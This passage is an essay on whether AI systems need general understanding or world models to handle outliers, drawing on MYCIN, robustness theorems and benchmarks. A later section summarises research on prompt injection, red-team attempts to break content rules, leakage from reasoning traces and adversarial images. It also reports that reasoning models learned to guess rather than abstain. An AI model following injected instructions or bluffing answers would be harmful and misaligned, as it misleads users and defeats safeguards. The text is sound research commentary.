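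His example is MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on meningitis and on bacterial infections of the blood. In tests it did better than medical students and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists. It had rules about bacteria, symptoms, laboratory tests and antibiotics, but no concept of a doctor, a hospital or death. When a user entered a case of cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended only two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline. The drug would presumably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died long before then from the severe diarrhoea that cholera causes, which needs separate treatment.

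When someone entered a bacterium that was missing from its list, MYCIN instead replied "unrecognized response". Researchers came to understand the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease, for example, only after the program was complete. MYCIN was therefore safer with a bacterium its makers had never heard of than with one they had included. A list of known names was enough to catch the new bacterium, but catching the mistake about cholera took knowledge about patients.

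McCarthy still thought MYCIN worked reasonably well as long as its users had common sense and understood its limits. In a 1983 draft, *What is common sense and what programs need it*, he made the broader point that many useful programs need little common sense, but that until programs have some, a person has to judge whether a program is suitable for a given situation. On this view, either the machine or a person overseeing it must have the understanding. At Thule, too, there were people to catch the radar's mistake.

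The obvious reply to the fourth premise is that a machine may only have to notice that something is wrong and stop. Some of Marcus's own examples support this. In a 2016 interview that he quotes in his article on self-driving cars, he imagines a driver who meets a parade, sees a lot of people and decides to stop and wait. A car could do the same by stopping for any crowd, whether or not it recognized the crowd as a parade. It could also brake for the overturned trailer just because something solid was in its path.

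But stopping isn't always safe. A car that stops on a railway crossing makes things worse, and a warning system that goes silent whenever it is uncertain would be useless in a real attack. A system may also fail to detect that an input is unfamiliar. Nothing in MYCIN flagged cholera as a problem, and the network that mistook dogs for trucks did so with about its usual confidence.

#### Engineering without understanding

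Dietterich's article lists eight ideas for making AI systems robust. Four concern "known unknowns", uncertainties that the designers have included in the model: optimising against an adversary with a limited budget of changes, penalising needlessly complex models, planning for bad outcomes, and drawing conclusions that hold under a range of probabilities.

Planning for bad outcomes shows how much protection such methods can give. A planner normally chooses the actions with the best average result. It can instead maximise the average of the worst 10% of results, a measure called conditional value at risk. In Dietterich's illustration, this raises the average of the worst tenth from 3.06 to 3.94, at the price of fewer very good results. He reports a proof that the cautious planner gets a further benefit. For a worst share α, its plan is also the best one against an adversary who can multiply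 the probabilities in the model, as long as the multipliers along any course of events have a product of no more than

η = 1/α

With α = 0.1, the plan allows for errors of up to a factor of ten, and the designers don't need to know which probabilities are wrong. But if the model gives zero probability to a radar echo from the moon, multiplying by ten still gives zero, so this kind of caution can't make up for the omission.

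The other ideas are meant for "unknown unknowns", the things that the model leaves out:

- *Detecting that the model has failed.* Dietterich's group had trained a classifier to recognise 54 kinds of freshwater insect, but real samples also contained leaves, twigs and other creatures. When the group rejected images with low confidence, more than 20% of the novel objects still got through, at a setting that also rejected more than 20% of the familiar insects. In another test, with the letters A and B as the familiar data, missing fewer than 5% of the other letters meant rejecting half of the As and Bs.
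- *Causal models*, which describe what causes what instead of what tends to occur together. Their predictions can hold in a new place as long as the causes there are the same.
- *Portfolios of methods.* A program called SATzilla chose among several programs that solve logic puzzles. It solved 92% of a set of 1,490 problems within the time limit, while the best single program solved 80%.
- *Expanding the model* with more facts about the world.

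SATzilla is a good example of robustness without understanding, but it can check whether a proposed solution to a logic puzzle is correct. Most systems can't check their answers this way. A car, for example, has no equivalent test for whether the object ahead is a trailer.

Dietterich's list is only a partial counterexample to the fourth premise, because it also calls for portfolios of knowledge. With these, a system identifies an object by its shape, its function and its usual surroundings, so it can recognise an unusual arch even when one of these cues fails. He calls this "multifaceted understanding". When he discusses expanding the model, he writes that existing systems fail mainly because they have "a model of almost nothing". He thus asks for broader knowledge even though he approaches the problem as an engineer, but he doesn't claim that it has to reach human breadth. *AI in Open Worlds*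 (Dietterich, 2024), the slides for a talk, reports progress on detecting anomalies and near misses.

Dietterich's remarks on biology count more strongly against the premise that handling outliers requires general understanding. Natural selection has produced organisms that survive in a complicated and dangerous world although their internal models are incomplete and perhaps inaccurate. They rely on spare copies of genes, several chemical routes to the same molecule, and large, varied and widely scattered populations. This shows that a *species* can be robust with very little cognition. But the method depends on many individuals dying, so no car maker could adopt it.

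#### Knowing when to use which method

A narrower version of the fourth premise replaces general understanding with metacognition. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) start from how wise people handle problems that analysis can't solve, including situations far outside their experience. These people use simple rules of thumb and causal stories, and they need metacognition to manage them. As Johnson and colleagues describe it, this means looking for missing information, choosing between conflicting strategies, and checking the result for absurdity before acting on it.

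In one of their examples, a world-class cardiologist doesn't understand a patient's symptoms and asks a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better. Her skill lies in recognising the gap in her understanding and knowing who can fill it. The people who doubted the warning from Thule did something similar when they asked whether a Soviet attack was plausible that day.

Johnson and colleagues argue that AI systems with metacognition would be more consistent, less biased and better able to adapt to new inputs. They support this proposal with psychology but don't test it on a machine. Some of their points support the other side. They note that rules of thumb can do better than elaborate optimisation in unfamiliar situations, because simple rules are less closely fitted to past data. One mechanism they suggest, a checkpoint that makes a system pause when its confidence drops below a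 threshold, is close to an ordinary detector and would miss the same confident mistakes. They also leave open where metacognition would help too little to be worthwhile.

### When "understanding" changes its meaning

In the examples, "understanding" usually means knowing one relevant fact. Someone who knows that cholera patients need treatment for diarrhoea can correct MYCIN, and someone who knew where Khrushchev was had a reason to doubt the radar. In the argument's conclusion, "understanding" means a general ability to find the relevant knowledge in any situation. The examples alone don't show that this ability is necessary, because an engineer can add each fact once the need for it is clear. Engineers could have programmed the Thule radar to ignore echoes from the direction of the moon, whose position is predictable.

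Defenders reply that the engineer adds the fact only after the failure, and that the next failure will call for a different one. This is the best reason to want general knowledge. But some precautions work even when nobody has foreseen the particular failure. A rule that no single radar can trigger a launch would have protected against false alarms caused by the moon, a flock of birds or a faulty chip. The dispute is then about how many unforeseen failures such broad precautions can cover.

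Marcus's claims vary in strength too. In 2020 he described robust AI as a more modest goal than artificial general intelligence (AGI), and he defined the "deep understanding" it requires as the ability to answer a journalist's questions about any scenario: who, what, where, why, when and how. In his essay on outliers, he argues that AGI can't be near because nobody has a general solution to the outlier problem. That argument assumes AGI must be able to handle outliers, but it doesn't show that a system needs AGI to handle them.

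François Chollet, an AI researcher, comes close to making the ability to handle unforeseen situations part of the definition of intelligence. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. If one program learns to sort pets from fifty photographs and another needs ten million to do equally well, the first is more intelligent, other things being equal. Chollet cares most about situations that neither the system nor its developer anticipated, because a developer with enough data can produce high skill at almost any known task. He built the ARC-AGI puzzles to test this ability, and recent models have solved many of them.

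If intelligence means adapting efficiently to unanticipated situations, then a system that does so is intelligent to that extent, but it may still lack common sense or a human range of knowledge. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. The definition also leaves out cases in which a system copes without learning anything, such as a car that brakes for an overturned trailer.

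Smith had in mind a more demanding ability, which he called "judgment" in his 2019 book, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. It involves commitment to the world itself and responsibility for what one does in it, and he contrasted it with "reckoning", the calculation at which computers excel. In his 1985 paper, he relied on a similar contrast. A soldier who follows an order to kill civilians is guilty of a crime, because people expect soldiers to interpret their orders and notice when an order no longer fits the situation. But Smith wrote that even a truly responsible computer would make mistakes, because its models would still leave things out. If he is right, no amount of understanding can make the handling of unforeseen inputs perfect, and the argument can succeed only if the standard is acceptable handling.

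### What would count as evidence?

Before testing a system, defenders and opponents of this argument need to agree on a standard for acceptable handling of unforeseen inputs and on which capacities count as general understanding. Otherwise defenders can credit any successful machine with understanding, and opponents can describe any machine as mere pattern matching.

A long record of success by a system without those capacities would count against the argument only if it included many situations that were missing from the training data, because an uneventful year on familiar roads tests very little. If remote operators noticed the odd situations and took over, the record would be evidence about machines and people together, as it was with MYCIN and its doctors.

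The opposing view, that systems can handle outliers without general understanding, would be hard to defend if failures in new kinds of situations stayed as frequent and harmful as before while developers added data, better detectors and better ways of stopping. It would be even harder to defend if a system with broad knowledge, using the same sensors and brakes, failed much less often in those situations.

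Such a comparison is harder to arrange now than in MYCIN's time, because many systems combine a narrow controller with a model trained on text and images of every kind. If the combined system does well, researchers can't tell from that result which part was responsible. They could find out by testing the system with and without the broad model, keeping everything else the same and using the same set of situations, all new to both versions.

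## Has anyone proved that coping with change requires a model of the world?

An experiment of that kind would test only particular systems, whereas a theorem could cover every possible system. Since 1970, several researchers have tried to prove that success at certain tasks requires a world model, which lets a system predict the results of its actions. A world model is much less than general understanding, but if a machine can't cope with change without one, familiarity scores and prepared responses are not enough.

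### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), Conant and Ashby claimed that controlling a system successfully requires modeling it. They worked in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, and hoped their theorem would give brain science a theoretical basis.

In their set-up, a system is in some state s, a regulator responds with an action r, and the two together determine an outcome z. The regulator is successful if the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible:

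H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy measures how much the outcomes vary, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same. Conant and Ashby proved that in the simplest regulators that minimize this entropy, the action is a function of the system's state, r = h(s).

The proof starts with a regulator that sometimes responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes. It could make the more common of those outcomes even more common by using the response that leads to it more often. This would lower the entropy of the outcomes, so the regulator wasn't one of the most successful. If both responses lead to the same outcome, the regulator needs only one of them.

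Conant and Ashby called a regulator of this kind a model of the system, which is a very weak use of the word. Suppose that closing the shutters keeps a greenhouse at 20 °C in any weather. A regulator that always closes them is optimal, and a constant response is still a function of the weather, so the regulator counts as a model of the weather. Their measure of success, entropy, is weak too, because it is the same for a greenhouse that is always at 50 °C as for one that is always at 20 °C. They also admitted that some equally successful regulators are not models, and called these unnecessarily complex.

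John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system's state, so it has nothing to work out. He repaired the theorem by changing the task. Suppose a delivery drone measures the wind in the morning and learns only in the afternoon which of many flights it has to make. If two morning readings justify different forecasts, and at least one possible flight calls for a different choice under each forecast, the drone has to remember the difference. If memory is also costly, so that the drone stores no more than it needs, its memory must be equivalent to the probabilities

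P(wind | morning readings)

This is a model in a much stronger sense, because the memory holds exactly the information about the wind that is in the readings. But the proof requires perfect decisions and the smallest possible memory, and few real machines meet either condition.

### Reading a causal model off an agent's choices

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, directly address distribution shift. They describe a task as a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. One node is the agent's decision, another is its payoff, and the rest are variables in the environment, some of which the agent may never observe. For a car approaching a bend, for example, frost causes ice, and the payoff depends on the ice and the car's speed.

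A shift is an intervention on the environment's variables. It may fix a variable at some value, move it by a constant amount, or swap yes and no, as long as the rule for changing one variable doesn't depend on the others. Shifts can also be mixed, so that each occurs with some probability. The measure of success is regret:

δ = expected payoff of the best policy − expected payoff of the agent's policy

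Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision does not change the environmental variables that affect its payoff, and that no single policy is best in every environment. They prove that, for almost all such tasks, if an agent chooses optimally under every mixture of these shifts, its choices determine the causal graph of every variable that influences the payoff, along with all the graph's probabilities. The exceptions require finely balanced numbers, as when a variable changes how much the payoff varies but never its average.

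A small example illustrates the proof. The car can keep its speed or slow down, and it can't see whether there is ice.

| | Dry bend | Icy bend |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 1 | −9 |
| Slow down | 0 | 0 |

We know these payoffs and can observe the car's choices, but we don't know p, the share of bends that are icy. Suppose a lorry now clears the ice from some bends and leaves a share q untreated, and that the car is told q. The average advantage of keeping speed is

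q(1 − 10p) + (1 − q) · 1 = 1 − 10pq

A car that chooses optimally slows down when this is negative, so it switches at q = 1/(10p). If it switches when a third of the bends are untreated, then p = 0.3, so we have learned how common ice is by watching only the car's speed.

The same method also reveals causes. We force frost to be present, then absent, and find the switching point in each case. Where ice is too rare for the car ever to slow down, we mix in icy bends instead of dry ones. Suppose we find that 55% of bends are icy with frost and 5% without. Then frost affects ice, and because the graph can't contain loops, ice doesn't affect frost. Since 30% of all bends are icy, half of them must have frost. We can infer all of this from the car's choices, even though it may never have observed frost or ice.

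Real agents are not optimal. If the car's regret never exceeds 0.2, the car can choose wrongly only where the two speeds are worth almost the same. It must therefore switch speeds somewhere between q = 0.27 and q = 0.40, which puts p between 25% and 37.5%. Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the regret when regret is small, although the recovered model may omit weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximate causal model can achieve low regret if it knows which shift has occurred.

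One consequence is that an agent trained only on ordinary data can't be guaranteed to cope with every shift without further assumptions. Records of frost and ice, for example, show that the two occur together, but in general they don't show which one causes the other. The theorems about detectors similarly show that familiar examples alone are not enough.

### Agents with many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) considered an agent that faces new goals instead of new environments. The environment has a fixed, finite set of states. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and the agent can always see which state it is in. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals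 in its longest sequence.

The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. From the agent's choices, one can then calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The table gives this limit for a transition that happens half the time, where it is largest.

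| Depth of goals | Failure rate 0 | Failure rate 50% | Failure rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 5,001 | 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.03 |

Making the goals four times as long roughly halves the possible error. Even an agent that usually fails can contain an accurate model if its goals are long enough. When the failure rate is small and the goals are long, the error shrinks faster than you would expect from the table, roughly as δ/√n plus a term in 1/n.

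The proof uses goals that can be met in either of two ways. Suppose a robot has to push a stiff door 100 times, and its first move commits it to one of two bets: that the door will open at most r times, or that it will open more than r times. If the door opens on 70% of pushes, an optimal robot bets on "more than r" for every r up to 69 and on "at most r" from 70 onwards, so the point where it switches reveals the 70%. A robot with a failure rate of 50% may choose the worse bet only if that bet has at least half the better bet's chance of success. This happens only when r is from 68 to 71, so even this robot's choices reveal the probability to within about two percentage points.

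The requirement for a world model doesn't apply to agents that look only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent's goals all concern the state immediately after its first action, then even perfect choices don't narrow the possible range of any transition probability. To get through the door at once, the robot only has to know that pushing works more often than pulling. It would make the same choice whether pushing worked 90% or 30% of the time, as long as pulling worked less often.

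They also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the goals got deeper, at about the rate the theorem predicts.

#### Extensions from 2026

The 2025 proof assumes that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions but requires a failure rate below 50%. In the door example, this limit is needed because a robot that tosses a coin to choose its bet has at least half the best possible chance of success, whatever the door does, so we can't learn anything about the door from its bets.

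Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the limit on failure at every goal with a limit on average failure over a set of test goals. He also proves that an agent that sees only part of its environment can achieve low average regret only if its memory distinguishes histories that call for clearly different predictions. The recovered model can be used to predict what will happen if a car brakes, but not, in general, to determine whether a car that kept its speed and skidded would have stayed on the road if it had braked.

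Average regret is easier to measure in practice than worst-case regret, but an agent with an average regret of 1% could still fail completely at one test goal in a hundred. Nayebi also points out that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

### How much of this applies to unforeseen inputs?

Both main theorems fix the variables or states in advance. Richens and Everitt allow any change in how often the known variables take their values, including combinations that never occurred in training, but they exclude shifts that add new variables. Their theorem therefore covers ice in July, but not an electric scooter if frost and ice are the only variables. The 2025 theorem also requires the effects of actions to stay the same, so it does not cover a robot that loses a leg.

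A defender could choose more basic variables, such as the pixels of a camera image, so that a scooter is only a new combination of pixel values. But the theorem then applies only to agents with low regret under every possible distribution of pixels, and adversarial attacks on image classifiers suggest that no existing system is close to that.

The agent in the 2024 theorem is also told which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt argue that this makes their result stronger, because an agent that copes without being told could also cope when told, by ignoring the information. Their argument holds for the claim that a causal model is necessary, but the converse, that a causal model is sufficient, depends on the agent having this information. A car with a perfect model of frost and ice will still misjudge the bends if it doesn't know that the lorry has been. For unforeseen changes, the system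 needs to find out what has changed as well as have a causal model. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a planner that keeps probabilities for which shift has occurred as well as for the current state, though the shifts it considers are still interventions on a given causal model.

Even when the variables are known, the theorem is weakest for rare events, which is where the argument about outliers most depends on it. For a transition that happens once in a thousand tries, a perfect agent with goals of depth 201 may have an error of up to 0.003, three times the probability itself, so it could treat the event as impossible. Guaranteeing an error of no more than half the probability would require goals with about 8,000 sub-goals, or about 8 million for an event with a chance of one in a million. Richens and colleagues acknowledge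 that an agent need not learn such transitions.

The most important limitation concerns the standard of success. A car that slows down for every bend has a regret of at most 1 per bend, reached when all the bends are dry, whereas a car that always keeps its speed could lose 9. If a regret of 1 is acceptable, the car that slows down meets the standard under every possible shift, yet nobody could learn anything about frost or ice from its choices. It would also cope with spilled oil or wet leaves, even if its makers had never thought of them.

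A cautious default can therefore replace a model when caution does little harm. But suppose that slowing down on a dry bend often leads to a collision from behind, with a payoff of −9. Neither constant rule is then acceptable, and the car needs some information about when ice is likely. The theorems apply fully only when every simple response is sometimes very bad and the standard allows little regret. The claim that coping with outliers requires a world model is much stronger for a car on a crowded motorway than for the animal shelter, which can always set a strange photograph aside in a tray.

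Where the theorems apply, they also limit what designers can achieve by training in advance. Richens and colleagues argue that if nobody can learn an accurate model of some domain, no agent can be guaranteed to succeed at long tasks there, so agents will have to keep learning as they act. They also note that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. An agent could plan for any goal using the fact that frost and ice occur together, but once a lorry removes the ice and leaves the frost, the agent needs to know which causes which.

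### Containing a model and reasoning with one

In all the recovery proofs, someone outside the agent does the calculation. We used the car's switching point and the payoffs to work out that 30% of bends are icy. The car might contain only the rule "slow down if more than a third of the bends are untreated". That rule carries the same information as the 30%, but the car may have no way to use that information for anything else, such as predicting how many bends will be icy tomorrow. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

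An even weaker notion of having a model depends on the observer. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks apparently without a model. They prove that an observer can still interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having one. If every successful regulator has a model in this sense, having one is not evidence of cognition.

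The 2025 theorem requires more than this, because the recovered model has to match the real environment. But a large table of answers could still meet that requirement. The test environment has 20 states and 5 actions, which gives 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. If recovering each probability takes about 100 either-or goals, a table with 200,000 entries could store the right first move for every goal. An agent that looked up its moves in this table would contain a recoverable model without doing anything that resembles reasoning.

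A table soon becomes impractical if the agent has to handle every goal and not just the ones in the proof. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so no machine could store an answer for each. A compact system has to compute its answers from something smaller, and a model of the environment is an obvious candidate. Wentworth's repaired theorem proves a similar idea, but only for an agent that makes perfect decisions and uses minimal memory. For other agents, the idea is plausible but unproven.

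Researchers can test whether a system uses its model of the world by changing the model and observing what the system does. Richens and Everitt describe one such experiment, on a language model that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The experimenters found a representation of the board inside the network and altered it. The predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even when the new position was unlike any in the training data, so the network was using the representation, at least to predict legal moves. But the altered positions all consisted of ordinary pieces on an ordinary board, so the experiment didn't test how the network would respond to a new kind of piece.

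## Do models that reason and have broad knowledge handle novelty better?

A network that has only processed Othello games has learned little that would help it handle a new kind of piece. A model trained on a large part of the internet has much more knowledge to draw on, and many newer models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Such models have at least some of the general knowledge that Marcus and others think is needed to handle outliers. A vision-language model (VLM), which learns from images and text together and can describe a scene in words, would very probably recognise the shelter's airplane and could explain why it belongs in neither album.

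An airplane is an easy case because airplanes appear so often on the internet. Researchers have made the test harder with barely visible objects, unanswerable questions, inputs from attackers, and games given without explanation.

### Unusual scenes

Finding something new for a VLM is hard because its training data is enormous and often secret. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for common objects in circumstances that the training probably covered poorly, rather than for missing categories. They expected poor coverage where an object has little to do with the main subject of the picture or looks unusual.

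Their method uses two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to score how well a label fits an image. The researchers took everyday photographs and street scenes from public collections. They flagged an image-label pair if its score was very low or if another label scored higher. Pairs flagged by both models form a hard set, and pairs flagged by only one form an easier set. The benchmark has about 40,000 pairs, 18,000 of them hard. For each pair, a VLM answers two questions, whether the image contains the object and whether it does not, so a model that always answers "yes" gets half the questions right.

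OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 92% of the time on ordinary pairs, 73% on the easier set and 65% on the hard set. Guessing gives 50%, so its lead over guessing fell from 42 percentage points on ordinary pairs to 15 on the hard set. All ten models did worse on hard pairs than on ordinary ones, mostly by 20 to 30 percentage points. The categories were common, such as people and vehicles, so the models did not fail for lack of knowledge about the objects.

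Lin and colleagues then asked the models to work through the information step by step before answering. The table gives the accuracy of five models.

| Model | Ordinary pairs | Ordinary, step by step | Hard pairs | Hard, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 91% | 94% | 64% | 73% |
| InternVL2-8B | 91% | 93% | 59% | 69% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 91% | 91% | 67% | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 93% | 74% | 66% | 61% |
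| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 85% | 65% | 63% | 64% |

When prompted to think step by step, two of these models gained about ten points on hard pairs, while two others lost nearly 20 points on ordinary ones. GPT-4o's score on ordinary pairs also fell, from 92% to 78%. But such prompting is a weak substitute for training a model to reason, and these models are older than the reasoning models of 2026.

The benchmark also has a circularity problem. It selects pairs on which CLIP and BLIP-2 do badly, and some of the tested models use CLIP to read images, so the selection partly targets their known weak points. When the researchers used other scoring models, accuracy changed by only about two points, which suggests that the hard pairs are hard for VLMs in general. It is less certain that they are out-of-distribution (OOD). For open models, Lin and colleagues estimated how often similar pairs occur in the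 training data and found very little overlap. For closed models such as GPT-4o, their only evidence that the pairs are OOD is the drop in accuracy, so the drop can't also show how those models handle OOD inputs. It might instead reflect images that are hard for people too, such as a bicycle half hidden behind a van.

#### Asking a language model whether a scene is odd

A robot's designers may care more about whether the whole scene makes sense than about any one object. In 2023, Elhafsi and colleagues used a language model to judge this. A moving robot can't wait for a long chain of reasoning about every camera image, so in 2024 Sinha and colleagues combined a fast detector with a slower model that reasons about what the detector has found.

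A second stage could also greatly reduce false alarms. Take the earlier example of a detector that processes a million inputs, 100 of them novel, and raises 95 true alarms and about 50,000 false ones. Suppose a reasoning model examines each alarm, dismisses 99% of the false ones and keeps 90% of the true ones. About 500 false alarms and 86 true ones remain, so one alarm in seven is real instead of one in 527. (The success rates of the reasoning model are invented.)

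The second stage can't recover the five novel inputs that the detector missed, because it never receives them. It also depends on what the vision system passes on, so a language model's knowledge of cyclists doesn't help if the camera software overlooks a half-hidden one. OODBench suggests that this matters. In one test, GPT-4o correctly said whether an object was present in 95% of ordinary cases but only 76% of hard ones.

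### Questions without an answer

Someone writes that a vet has prescribed their dog 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram, and asks how much to give her. Without the dog's weight, the only good response is to ask for it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions of this sort. Some lack a necessary detail, some rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and some have an answer that changed after the model's training, such as which team Lionel Messi plays for. The researchers made some of the mathematics and science questions by deleting everything before the final question from ordinary problems.

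The main measure is the share of these questions on which the model abstains. Another language model decides whether a response counts as abstention, and it was right 88% of the time on a sample that people had also labelled. Results ranged from near-perfect abstention on one collection of questions whose answers are famously unknown to almost none on a medical collection. Model size made little difference, as the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 abstained about as well on average as the 8-billion-parameter version.

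Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from. Both models in each pair had the same original training, so the comparison isolates the effect of the later training for reasoning fairly well. The reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average, and they abstained less even in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training emphasises. When one of the models was allowed to reason at greater length, it solved more of the solvable problems but did not abstain more often on the unsolvable ones, and on one collection it abstained less.

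Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training reward is the cause. During this kind of training, a program checks the model's final answer and rewards the model if the answer is correct. If every practice problem has an answer, abstaining earns nothing, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 5% of the full reward on average. The model therefore learns to guess even when it is unlikely to be right.

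The written reasoning often included doubts, but the final answer was definite anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues found that both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often, without many more unnecessary refusals, when the instructions described the situations in which a model should not answer.

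That remedy suggests that much of the failure was a habit from training, which developers could change, although Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that better instructions would give a model a real ability to reason about uncertainty. The two reasoning models were early ones, and more reasoning had mixed effects on OpenAI's o1. The study is good evidence that a model can become better at solving problems without becoming better at abstaining. We can't infer from it how often the models of late 2026 make this mistake, since their developers may have trained them differently.

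A question can also be familiar but unanswerable. Questions about doses are common, so a familiarity score would probably not flag this one. To detect the problem, the model has to compare the information it has with what the answer requires, which is much closer to metacognition than measuring familiarity is.

### Reasoning as a defence against attackers

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tried to defend two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, by letting them reason for longer. Unlike adversarial training, this defence needs no threat model. The models had no training against the attacks in the study and no information about them.

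In one group of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while an attacker controlled part of the text that it had been instructed to ignore. In another, it had to answer a question from a web page that also contained an attacker's instructions. In many of these tests, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning also tends to improve a model's performance on ordinary tasks, while adversarial training often harms it.

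Forty human testers also tried to get o1-preview to break OpenAI's content rules. They needed 11 attempts on average at the lowest of five levels of reasoning, close to 16 at each of the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. This is a useful gain, but an attacker can make 23 attempts in an afternoon.

Longer reasoning helped most when the rule was clear. Zaremba and colleagues found that it helped little with requests where even people disagree about whether an answer would be harmful. They compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law more reliably with more time but can't do much about a vague one. This limits longer reasoning as a defence against unforeseen inputs in particular, because rules tend to be vaguest about situations that their writers did not foresee.

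#### When the attacker can read the reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment with 12 open models and set the length of the reasoning, from 100 to 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). One model, QwQ-32B, ignored an attacker's instructions about 35% of the time with the shortest reasoning and 75% with the longest. They too found no clear gain from longer reasoning on openly harmful requests.

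These results count only the final answer. When Wu and colleagues examined the reasoning itself for material that the attacker wanted, the effect reversed. For one model, the share of cases in which the reasoning contained no such material fell from about 90% to less than 20% as the reasoning got longer. They explain this with a simple calculation. If each token has at least a small chance p of revealing something it shouldn't, the chance that at least one of L tokens does so is at least

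1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

With p = 1/10,000, this is 1% for 100 tokens but 80% for 16,000.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A secret password in the reasoning leaks as soon as someone can read the reasoning, but an attacker's instruction may do no harm if the model only repeats it and then rejects it. Hiding the reasoning helps, but Wu and colleagues warn that it isn't always enough, because some models use tools such as a web browser while reasoning and can cause harm before they reach a final answer.

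#### When the model can't read the input properly

Longer reasoning did much less against altered images. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) points out that when Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 that can process images, more reasoning reduced the attackers' success rate only from 46% to 39%. McDonald and colleagues propose that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data, because the model can then combine familiar parts to make sense of an unfamiliar whole.

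They tested this on three related VLMs with no, moderate or extensive adversarial training. An attacker altered an image to make the model produce a particular sentence, and the researchers measured how far the attacker still was from success. Then they added an instruction to ignore the text in the image. This raised the distance from 12.4 to 21.1 for the most heavily trained model, but only from 7.0 to 7.2 for the moderately trained one. The instruction did not help the model without adversarial training, and the attack succeeded.

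In another experiment, a larger reasoning model gained little from longer reasoning until the researchers retrained the part that processes images. One of the altered images showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. Before the retraining, the model mentioned the snout four times in its reasoning but concluded that it was absent, and so answered incorrectly. After the retraining, its reasoning noted the snout 28 times.

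Li and colleagues found the same dependence in a much simpler system, where a network that had never learned the difference between cats and dogs could not use it to detect dogs. Reasoning also has to start from the features the network extracts, and if an attack or an odd viewpoint has distorted them, more reasoning may only produce a longer justification for the mistake. Broad perception and reasoning are therefore complementary, and reasoning helps least when every part of an input is unlike the training data, though few real inputs are that strange.

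### Games without instructions

The tests described so far give the model a question. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, instead presents small computer games in which the player has to work out even the goal. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, and has to find out what each action does by trying it. The first level of a game is easy, and later levels combine the mechanisms that earlier ones introduced.

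The designers avoided words, numbers and cultural conventions, such as green for "go". The games rely only on basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that pursue goals. In testing, people solved all the games. The score depends on how few actions the player needs, in line with Chollet's view of intelligence as efficient learning. A program that tries actions at random therefore does badly even if it eventually finishes.

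To keep the games different from each other, the designers asked whether a single program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. This criterion is lenient. If two 1,000-line solutions share 800 lines, the joint program needs 1,200 lines instead of 2,000, which is only 40% shorter, so the pair passes.

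When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50% (after a later correction to the scoring). In July, ARC Prize scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.16%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

#### Why there are two scores for the same model

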